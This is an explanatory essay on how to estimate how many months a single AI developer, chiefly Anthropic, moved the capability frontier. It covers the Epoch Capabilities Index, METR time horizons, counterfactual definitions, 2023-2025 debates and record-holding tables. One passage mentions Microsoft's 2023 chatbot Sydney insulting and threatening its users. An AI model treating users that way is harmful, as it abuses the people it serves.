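# Estimating how many months a single AI developer advanced the capability frontier

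## What does it mean to say that one lab moved the frontier by some months?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a new release from one often surpasses the last release from another. People who worry about the dangers of such systems disagree about whether a given company's work makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. They usually express the effect as a length of time, saying for example that a lab sped the industry up by three weeks, by six months, or not at all.

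People ask this question about Anthropic more than about its rivals because of the reason it gives for existing. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whoever builds it, so it is better for developers who care a lot about safety to work with the strongest systems than to leave them to others. The worry is that a company competing at the frontier also pushes it forward. The trade looks much better if that push amounts to a few days than if it amounts to a year. Defenders and critics of the argument therefore both want a number, but they often mean different things by it.

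### The frontier as a curve

The frontier at a given date is the highest capability that any developer's system has reached by then on a stated measure. Plotted against time, it looks like a staircase. It never falls, and it rises only when a lab releases a model that beats every earlier one.

A lab that is behind the frontier is behind it in two directions. The vertical gap is the difference in score on a given day. The horizontal gap is the time between the date when the frontier passed a certain score and the date when the lab gets there. Points on a scale mean little to anyone who doesn't work with the scale, so people prefer the horizontal gap, in months. The slope of the curve turns one into the other:

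months = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ (points gained per year)

If the frontier rises by 12 points a year, a lab six points below it is six months behind. If the frontier then starts rising twice as fast, the same six-point gap equals only three months, although neither that lab's model nor the leading one has changed.

### The two scales

Most of the numbers that follow use one of two scales. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, publishes one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of mathematics, programming and the like, into a single score. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates the index to the expected test score. The method gives more weight to tests that still separate strong models than to tests on which they all get nearly full marks. Epoch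 estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several tests, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four results.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale is meant to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

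For September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (on software engineering tests alone the order flips). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors have since taken the top two places.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, those two points equal 1.7 months. Among models of the older kind, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so the same two points would equal four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis ignored the kind of model and looked for a single date when the frontier's rate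 of progress changed. It estimated that the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to 15, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. The choice of rate therefore matters rather little for recent models, but for models from 2023 or early 2024 it can change the number of months by half or more.

Because the record rises in steps, a model's delay in months depends on how you measure it. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.7, three points below the record of 142.7 then held by OpenAI's o1. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two and a half months. But o1 had raised the record past 139.7 in a single jump on 17 December, so R1 reached that level 34 days after the record did. Epoch's smooth trend line crosses 139.7 in mid-November, which makes the delay 67 days. All three are correct answers to slightly different questions,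 so an estimate in months should come with the method used.

The scores are also too uncertain to support a claim that one lab led another by a few weeks. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of frontier progress. Some of that error probably cancels when two models took the same tests. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can change who was ahead. In its data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point.

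METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with more natural units. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, run the model on the tasks, and fit a curve of the model's chance of success against the expert's time. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

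Horizons grow by doubling, so the conversion into months uses a doubling time instead of a slope:

months = (doubling time in months) × log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon)

In the METR figures that Epoch AI tabulated, the record time horizon rose from 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is nearly four doublings in 17 months, or one every 4.3 months. ECI agrees rather well with this pace. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that five ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon, and at 14 points a year, five points also take 4.3 months. Other fits give faster growth. When METR (2026) moved to a new collection of tasks, its horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

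Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days apart in November 2025, with time horizons of 289 and 162 minutes. The gap is 0.84 of a doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one. The uncertainty is much larger than either figure, because the interval around Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. That is three and a half doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at the slower rate.

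In the latest reading on this scale, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Of the two measures, only the ECI still gives a usable distance for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Lead, response lag and advance

Given a curve and a scale, we can separate the quantities people conflate when they talk about how many months a lab moved the frontier. Suppose lab A releases a record-setting model in January. Lab B has been preparing an equally capable model and would release it in May whatever A did. Lab C reaches the same level in August.

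A's lead is how long its best model stays ahead of every rival's, which is four months here. A rival's response lag is the time from A's release to that rival's matching release, so B's lag is four months and C's is seven. If A releases nothing more, its lead equals the shortest of its rivals' lags. If A releases a better model in April, B's lag behind the January model is still four months, but A's lead continues past May because B has only matched a model that A has already replaced.

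The word "response" is a bit misleading here, because B's model was due in May anyway. The lag is the difference between two release dates, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether the earlier release caused the later one.

A lab's advance at a given capability level is how much earlier the industry reaches that level because of the lab. Estimating it requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the lab not existed or not acted. Suppose lab A releases a model in January at capability level X, which the industry would otherwise have reached in May. The frontier is higher than it would have been without A from January to May and the same from May onwards, so A's advance at X is four months. Now suppose lab B will be the first to reach a higher level, Y, the following February, and would do so on the same date without A. A's advance at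 Y is then zero.

So "A moved the frontier by four months" is true of X but false of Y, and anyone concerned about a dangerous system further up the capability curve cares about Y.

Suppose instead that the January model alarms B's managers, and they reassign people and chips to catch up. B then matches A in March and reaches Y in December rather than February.

| | B keeps to its schedule | B hurries |
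|---|---|---|
| A's lead | 4 months | 2 months |
| B's response lag | 4 months | 2 months |
| Advance at level X | 4 months | 4 months |
| Advance at level Y | 0 | 2 months |

When B hurries, A's lead halves and the advance at Y goes up. A short lead can therefore mean that A changed a great deal, but it can also mean that B was about to release anyway. A long lead can mean that A's rivals paid it no attention. So the lead can't be used as even a rough estimate of the advance without further evidence about what B was going to do.

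### What the number has to name

Written out, the definition is a subtraction:

advance(c) = T_without(c) − T_with(c)

Here c is a level of capability, T_with(c) is the date when some developer's system reached it, and T_without(c) is the date when one would have reached it in the counterfactual. A positive advance means the lab brought c forward. The advance can also be negative, because a lab could delay c by drawing away researchers who would have made faster progress elsewhere, or by persuading its rivals to wait.

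The date a capability actually arrived is fairly easy to find, though outsiders generally see a model only when its developer releases it, perhaps months after it first ran inside the company. Nobody observes the date it would have arrived without the developer's contribution, so it has to be inferred by argument, starting from a claim that specifies a capability, a measure and a counterfactual. "Anthropic sped up AI by a month" specifies none of these. A testable version that specifies all three is "If Anthropic had withheld Claude Fable 5, the first model to score 162 on the ECI would have appeared a month later."

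Of the three, the counterfactual probably causes the most trouble. One version removes a single release. The lab still hires, competes for customers, and may use the model in-house, but rivals never see the model or study its outputs, and the lab never sells it. Estimates of this kind will tend to be small because so much stays the same.

The other version removes the lab altogether. For Anthropic, that means removing everything since 2021, including the research it published, the money it raised and the pressure it put on OpenAI and Google. But its staff would still have worked somewhere, and quite a few of them might have worked at OpenAI. Suppose that if the invented lab A had never existed, half its engineers would have joined B, and B would have reached X in February. A's advance at X is then one month, compared with four when only its January release is withheld. Removing the whole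 lab could also give a larger advance than withholding the release, if A's presence had drawn billions of dollars into the field that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

In an intermediate case, the lab exists and does its safety research but never releases a model that sets a record. This is perhaps the closest case to a choice that Anthropic's managers actually have, because they can't undo the company's founding.

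Nobody can observe when the frontier would have reached the same level without a given lab, and a trend line fitted to actual releases can't supply that date. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. Epoch AI's trend line stood at just under 162 that day and reached 162.5 about two weeks later, but this gap doesn't establish that Anthropic advanced the frontier by two weeks. Epoch fitted the line to thirteen record-setting models, including Fable 5. More importantly, ten of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google. If competition with Anthropic had made those companies work faster for years, the slope would already include the extra speed, and Fable 5 would still land close to the line. A model that arrives exactly on trend is therefore compatible with an advance of zero or of a year.

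## What have people estimated, and how did they reach their numbers?

Estimating how far a lab advanced the frontier requires judging when the same capabilities would have arrived without it, and few people have done so publicly. Nearly all the estimates come from discussions in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), when Anthropic had only just begun to offer its own model, Claude. Some concern ChatGPT or its training method rather than Anthropic, but they are still useful because the people who made them explained more of their reasoning.

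The debaters mostly talk about "timelines", meaning the time left until AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Shortening timelines by a month means AI reaches that level a month earlier.

### Campos and Karnofsky on Anthropic's existence

The best-known figure for Anthropic comes from a 2023 exchange between Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky had listed a successful and careful AI lab among the things that could reduce the risk from AI. Campos objected that when such a lab stays at the frontier and sells its models, the leading company feels threatened and hurries. Karnofsky agreed that such a lab would have this effect but thought it would be small, since in a field with many companies the leader would feel plenty of pressure whatever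 any one of them did, and he asked Campos for a number.

Campos first disputed the premise about many companies. Judging by what companies had released, he counted only OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google had not been a serious competitor for the previous seven months. He thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before improving on ChatGPT, and then on a plain GPT-4 without plugins or the ability to run code. He was also generally suspicious of the argument that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it overstates how certain the counterfactual is and leaves out side effects, such as another strong company showing investors that competing with the leader is possible.

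He estimated that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two product features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had shortened AI timelines by 3 to 5 months. He attributed most of those months to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which he thought OpenAI had probably released earlier because of Anthropic. He left out other effects, such as added demand for chips, because he couldn't estimate them even roughly.

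Taken literally, this is a large claim. It implies that the industry moved between a third and a half faster, covering in nine months what would otherwise have taken 12 to 14, because of a company that had no public product for most of that period. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, so the pressure on OpenAI before ChatGPT must have come from what OpenAI's managers knew or feared about Anthropic's unreleased work, and Campos offered no evidence about that.

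Karnofsky mainly replied that it is a big leap from "a product came out N months earlier" to "transformative AI will arrive N months earlier". In the terms of the first section, Campos had estimated an advance at the level of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and assumed the same advance at a much higher level.

Campos answered that, if anything, N months is a lower bound, because an earlier ChatGPT brings in money, researchers and chip orders earlier, and earlier AI helps build the next AI. He also thought ChatGPT was more than an ordinary product release because it had changed the whole field.

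Karnofsky rejected the lower bound. Suppose OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the same date. Research and training would have gone on in the meantime, mostly at companies that already had enough money to go at about full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came. How much the delay mattered then depends on what draws money into the field, and he described two possibilities:

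- ChatGPT created so much excitement that the only remaining limit on new money and talent was the time they took to arrive. A release three months earlier then starts that clock three months earlier.
- Investment follows the best capabilities that people can see. GPT-4 would then have drawn in roughly the same money in March 2023 whether or not ChatGPT came first, and the timing of ChatGPT hardly matters.

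He guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. He added that an earlier ChatGPT also brought earlier attention from governments, which could slow progress later, and he couldn't see how the total could exceed three months. Demonstrations that excite investors were nearly certain to happen before transformative AI, and moving all of them forward by three months moves transformative AI forward by three months. For it to move further, the intervals between later events must shrink as well. Campos thought AI speeding up AI research would shrink them, but he didn't estimate by how much.

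Campos and Karnofsky also considered different scenarios. Campos removed Anthropic and assumed both ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have come out later. Karnofsky delayed only ChatGPT and kept GPT-4's release date fixed, partly because press reports had suggested to him that OpenAI rushed out features it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4. Someone could accept everything Karnofsky said about ChatGPT and still agree with Campos if they believed Anthropic had also made OpenAI release GPT-4 early, which neither man confirmed or ruled out.

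Karnofsky was much more negative about careful labs in mid-2022 than in 2023, because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more lab could speed things up much less than before, but he remained ambivalent.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

A second argument, also from early 2023, was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train it to produce more of what people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 as a step towards making AI systems safe. Critics said his work had also made those systems easier to sell, and so sped up the arrival of dangerous ones.

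He called his answer a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, though not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and so cut timelines by "a few days". These figures are consistent, since four years is 1,461 days and 0.3% of that is a little over four days.

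Christiano was asking what would have happened if he had stayed out. He was sure others would have developed the method when it began to matter commercially. He also argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so by default their accidental contribution to progress should be small too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, thought this far too low. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. A year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, and the only other lab focused on capabilities to have built an RLHF system was Anthropic, whose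 staff had largely come from OpenAI. The gap was actually longer, since OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to converse, making it very easy to use, and releasing it to a public that didn't realise how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have got much the same result without RLHF by training the model on good example dialogues, and he had seen only modest differences between a GPT-3.5 model trained mainly on examples and its successor trained with RLHF.

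A partial test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released the chatbot Sydney, which insulted and threatened its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its behavior as a sign that training on examples does not produce a product a company can sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Since outsiders were guessing about Sydney's training, the case is weak evidence for either side.

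When Christiano called the $10 billion unreasonable, Habryka explained where it came from:

1. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft.
2. He guessed that the total could easily differ by half from one year to another, depending on the market and on which products took off. That is $100 billion to $250 billion.
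3. He attributed about half of that variation to products and the attention they attract, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. Ten billion is between 8% and 20% of that remainder. He found this a believable share for by far the biggest AI product in years, and he said that even 40% wouldn't seem crazy to him.

Each step is a round guess, and the second and third affect the estimate as much as the first. If products explained a tenth of the variation instead of half, ChatGPT would have to explain between 40% and all of that tenth to account for $10 billion.

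Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he more or less accepted the sum as a rise of 2 to 5% in the total. He then converted it into time. A rise of that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can) forward by 1 to 2 weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a single year. He gave no formula, but a simple one reproduces his figures:

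days gained = 365 × (rise in investment) × (years it lasts) × (responsiveness of progress to money)

Responsiveness is below one because doubling spending doesn't double the speed of progress, for example when there are too few skilled researchers to hire. With a responsiveness of 0.3, a 2 to 5% rise in spending gains two to five and a half days if it lasts one year, and one week to a little over two if it lasts three years. Allowing for everything else he could think of, Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have caused a delay of 1 to 4 weeks.

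Habryka started from the same rise and estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money following ChatGPT would go much more directly into building AGI than the average AI dollar, much of which pays for applications, so he gave it 3 to 5 times the weight. Applying that weight to Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. He went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and because he expected the new money to add to total investment rather than just replace other spending. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

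Much of the remaining gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates depends on how long the public would have taken to notice how good the models were without ChatGPT. Christiano thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the same date, ChatGPT moved the rush of money and attention forward by 15 weeks at most, and the industry already had a great deal of money before then. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would then mean that each week of earlier excitement brought AGI forward by at least half a week. That seems too high, unless starting with a chatbot made the competition between Google and Microsoft permanently fiercer. Habryka did believe something like that, and he worried that this competition would make regulation much harder as well as shorten timelines.

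### Do the claimed effects add up?

Before he knew how Habryka was counting, Christiano had raised an objection that applies to any estimate of this kind. He listed other things that people credit with large effects on AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. Christiano wrote that the effects should account for 100% of the variation in investment, not 100,000%, but they would account for far more than 100% if each were as large as the effect Habryka first seemed to give ChatGPT.

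He later corrected the arithmetic in a way that weakens the check. The effects of independent causes combine by adding their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations (the typical distance from the average). Suppose that AI investment in a given year could have turned out differently by a typical $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each worth $10 billion either way, are enough to produce that spread, because 100 × 10² = 100². Adding the same effects directly would give $1,000 billion. So a long list of $10 billion effects is less absurd than it looks, and the check does not rule out Habryka's figure.

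The same test works for labs and months. Suppose that, as seen from 2020, the date when some company would reach GPT-4's level had a standard deviation of six months, and so a variance of 36. Suppose also that each lab had an even chance of existing, and that its existence would bring the date forward by four months, the middle of Campos's range for Anthropic. Each lab would then shift the date two months either side of its average, adding 2² = 4 to the variance. Nine such labs would account for all of the variance, and six would account for 24 of the 36, leaving a third for the supply of chips, new research ideas, the state of the economy and everything else.

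A lab credited with a whole year accounts for the entire variance by itself, since 6² = 36. Anyone who believes in an effect that large must also believe the date was much harder to predict. Christiano described his disagreement with Habryka in similar terms. He thinks underlying conditions matter more, and that Habryka sees history as more random.

However, the check assumes that the causes are independent, and competing labs are not. In Campos's account, OpenAI and Anthropic each hurry because of the other. Without either one, the speed-up would disappear, so each can be credited with the same 3 to 5 months, and adding the two credits counts those months twice. Conversely, if five labs are all about to build the same model, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets an advance of zero, even though removing all five could delay the model by years. A set of estimates can therefore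 add up to too much or too little even when each is right about its own counterfactual. The check still exposes the inconsistency of crediting every lab, release and paper with months while believing that AI was bound to arrive at about this time.

### Later assessments

Since 2023 people have tended to describe Anthropic's effect in words rather than numbers. Raymond Arnold, who has written at length about Anthropic's plan, judged in 2025 that the company was shortening timelines "at least a little", though not by much. He reasoned that the frontier still had very few real competitors, perhaps two or three, so Anthropic's presence put some extra pressure on OpenAI to ship with less care. Even managers who don't care about catastrophe have ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as fixing bugs and security holes, and a strong rival makes them more willing to skip that work.

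Arnold, by contrast, thought that Anthropic had given away fairly little of its research. As far as he knew, it hadn't revealed much about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had shown how to build them. He worried more that Anthropic made the race worse without shortening it, because a company that openly aims to automate AI research and gain a lasting advantage may persuade other companies and governments that they must do the same.

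He was more critical of the past, and thought that Dario Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, had probably shortened timelines significantly. He didn't think this should decide what the company does now.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, published a long essay in 2025 that he described as a one-sided case and that deals mainly with the company's past. Much of its evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people called a model large if it used a few dozen, and he got his way although some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. Several future founders of Anthropic also published the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data,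 computing power and parameters, and Ellen thinks this gave rivals a recipe.

He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", and that Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles to it. He argues that without their models, Microsoft might not have made its first $1 billion investment in 2019, and OpenAI might have run short of computing power. Google's management didn't fully commit to language models until ChatGPT frightened it, and Hao reports that Chinese investors also held back until then.

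This is good evidence that the large companies were slow to spend, but the number of years is harder to support. According to the same account, GPT-3 had already prompted researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese firms to work on large models, and the head of Google's research division was pressing his company to pool its computing power for one. OpenAI would also have kept Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, who believed in scaling, if Amodei's group had refused to take part. Ellen notes that the group did not develop GPT alone. His figure is for a world without OpenAI, which would differ from ours more than a world in which Amodei's group left in 2018 or never founded Anthropic. He gives no figure for the years after 2021, and he concedes that none of the early Claude features he criticises was a major advance on what rivals had.

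Christiano's view is closer to Ellen's on one point. He wrote that the strongest argument that his circle had done harm was about safety-minded people helping to train language models and had little to do with RLHF. His estimate of a "few days" is for one person's share of that work, so it is consistent with a much larger effect for the whole team.

Others doubt that removing early supporters would have changed much. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, says its founders would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation.

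Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Robert Wiblin put the question to him again, asking whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would slow down if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow, mostly because some people who now work on capabilities would stop. If everyone in the world who considers AI as dangerous as he does stayed away from building it, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace in itself but thought the overall result would be bad. He acknowledges that his job and his wife's position give him a large financial stake in Anthropic.

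That thought experiment removes far more people than Anthropic employs, so he presumably thinks that removing Anthropic alone would do even less. In 2023 he and Campos discussed whether a rival makes OpenAI hurry, but in 2025 he was mostly counting the researchers who would be missing. If rivals do respond to Anthropic, that count leaves out part of Anthropic's effect.

| Author | Event | Figure | Mechanism | Counterfactual |
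|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos (2023) | Anthropic's existence, over about nine months | 3 to 5 months, as a lower bound | Competition makes OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner | No Anthropic |
| Karnofsky (2023) | ChatGPT's early release | No figure; disputes that the head start is a lower bound | Earlier money and talent, partly offset by earlier attention from governments | ChatGPT held back, GPT-4 on its actual date |
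| Christiano (2023) | His own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | A few tenths of a percent faster progress | Others develop RLHF later |
| Christiano (2023) | Release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Investment 2 to 5% higher, and smaller effects | OpenAI withholds ChatGPT |
| Habryka (2023) | Release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | $10 billion of investment, weighted 3 to 5 times, and a fiercer race | OpenAI withholds ChatGPT |
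| Arnold (2025) | Anthropic's current work | "At least a little" | Pressure on OpenAI to ship with less care | Anthropic leaves the race |
| Ellen (2025) | OpenAI's existence, with Anthropic's future founders leading the scaling | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT | Early scaling, published methods, Microsoft's money | No OpenAI |
| Karnofsky (2025) | Everyone who shares his view of the risk avoids AI companies | "A slight slowing down" | Fewer skilled people working on capabilities | Other companies take the money and much of the talent |

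## What do release dates show about a lab's lead?

The estimates so far rest on personal judgement about what OpenAI or Google would otherwise have done. Release dates are public, so they allow a more mechanical approach. An analyst can score every model on one scale, sort the models by release date, and keep only those that beat every earlier model. The time between one of these models and the next is how long the first held the record, and the distance between a lab's best model and the record is how far the lab trails.

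### How long a record stands

In July 2026 Epoch AI applied this method to its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 kept the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

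Anyone can repeat the count using the scores that Epoch AI published with data as of 1 September 2026. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days and o1 held it for 104. The top model changed 17 times if we count the change to Claude 3 Opus, and the median time at the top after GPT-4 was 48 days. GPT-4's run would still be long if its score were off by two points. It would have lasted ten months, until OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, if the true score were two points lower, and fourteen months, until GPT-4o, if it were two points higher.

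The median of seven weeks is easier to misread. "Changed hands" suggests that one company overtook another, but in eight of the 17 changes OpenAI replaced its own model. In early 2026 it set three records in eleven weeks. A company that releases more often shortens its own models' stay at the top without losing any ground, so it makes more sense to group the records by company:

| Record holder | From | Days held | Ended by |
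|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-preview and o1-mini |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | o3 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
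| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | GPT-6 Astra |

The last row goes beyond the September scores. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Over the whole period, OpenAI held the record on 80% of days, Anthropic on 17% and Google on 3%. The median unbroken stretch for which a company held the record was 85 days, nearly twice the median for a single model.

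The Decoder offers two readings of Epoch's finding: that GPT-4 was an outlier which rivals needed a year to match, and that competition has since become much fiercer. The first holds up well. The second is true if we compare GPT-4 with everything after it, but there is no clear trend since then. For the nine records that OpenAI set from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the first rival took between 42 and 216 days to match the score, with a median of 104, and the lags did not shrink steadily. The longest lag was for o3, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days. That difference is far smaller than the error in either score, so o3's lag could as easily be 84 days.

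### How far behind each lab is

The list of records leaves out labs that have never set one, such as DeepSeek and Meta. We can include them by comparing each lab's best model with a trend line through the records. A calculation from early 2026 subtracted the score of the best model a lab had released by a given day from the height of the line on that day, then converted the difference into months at Epoch's older rate of 15 points a year. The table gives the smallest and largest gap for five labs. Its last column applies the same method to Epoch's September scores at the newer rate of 14 points a year, using Epoch's projection of the line to 13 August 2026.

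| Lab | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Gap on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) | 2.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) | 6.3 months |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) | 1.7 months |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) | 8.0 months |
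| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) | 8.0 months |

Anthropic's smallest and largest gaps fall in the same month because a lab's gap changes abruptly when it releases a model. Between releases, a lab falls one month further behind the line every month, and on the day of a release it jumps forward. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.2 months behind just after, so any estimate of its gap depends heavily on the day you choose.

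The largest gaps also don't measure how long a lab needs to catch up, because a follower can advance much faster than the leader did. Meta's best model before April 2026 was the year-old Llama 4 Maverick, which scores 133. The day before Meta replaced it with Muse Spark, the company was nearly 23 months behind the line. Muse Spark scores 152.6, which put Meta six months behind. DeepSeek went from twelve months behind to less than two within about four weeks.

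A lab can lead every rival and still be behind the trend line. Anthropic never gets closer than 1.2 months to the line, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the highest-scoring model for 84 days in 2024. Record scores rose slowly until September 2024 and then jumped by about 13 points in just over three months, so a straight line through both periods passes above every model that existed that summer. Anthropic also held the record in August 2026 but was 1.7 months behind the line, because nobody had set a new record since June.

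A gap measured in points can also imply a very different lead from one measured in release dates. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and by four months on average. At 14 points a year, 8 points would correspond to nearly seven months. As with DeepSeek-R1, much of the difference probably comes from the steps in the record. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, raised the record from 150.3 to 153.1 in a single day. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to the benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the measured gap too small.

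### Deleting Anthropic's models

The record list can also give a crude estimate of Anthropic's advance if every Claude model is removed from Epoch's table and the rest is left unchanged. For each capability level that a Claude model reached first, the date when another company's model first reached it serves as an estimate of T_without. The advance at that level is the number of days between the two models' dates.

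The calculations below use Epoch's September scores but are not Epoch's findings. Three of the Claude models in the table set a record when they were released. Claude Opus 4.6 is included because it missed the record by less than a tenth of a point.

| Deleted model | Score (90% interval) | Best rival that day | Gain in points | Gain in months of progress | Days until a rival passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
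| Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 (122.1 to 128.9) | GPT-4, 126.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 (fixed) | GPT-4o, 128.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 86 |

The months of progress come from the slope, which is 6 points a year for the two 2024 models and 14 for Fable 5. They differ from the days in the last column because rivals rarely close a lead in the time the slope predicts. Fable 5's lead of 0.8 points equaled about three weeks of ordinary progress, but no rival set a record that summer, and then GPT-6 Astra went well past it with a score of 166. Rivals took 84 days to close all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.2-point lead, but they closed part of it sooner. Meta's Llama 3.1 had closed the first 0.17 points by July 2024, and an update to GPT-4o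 reached 129.05 in August.

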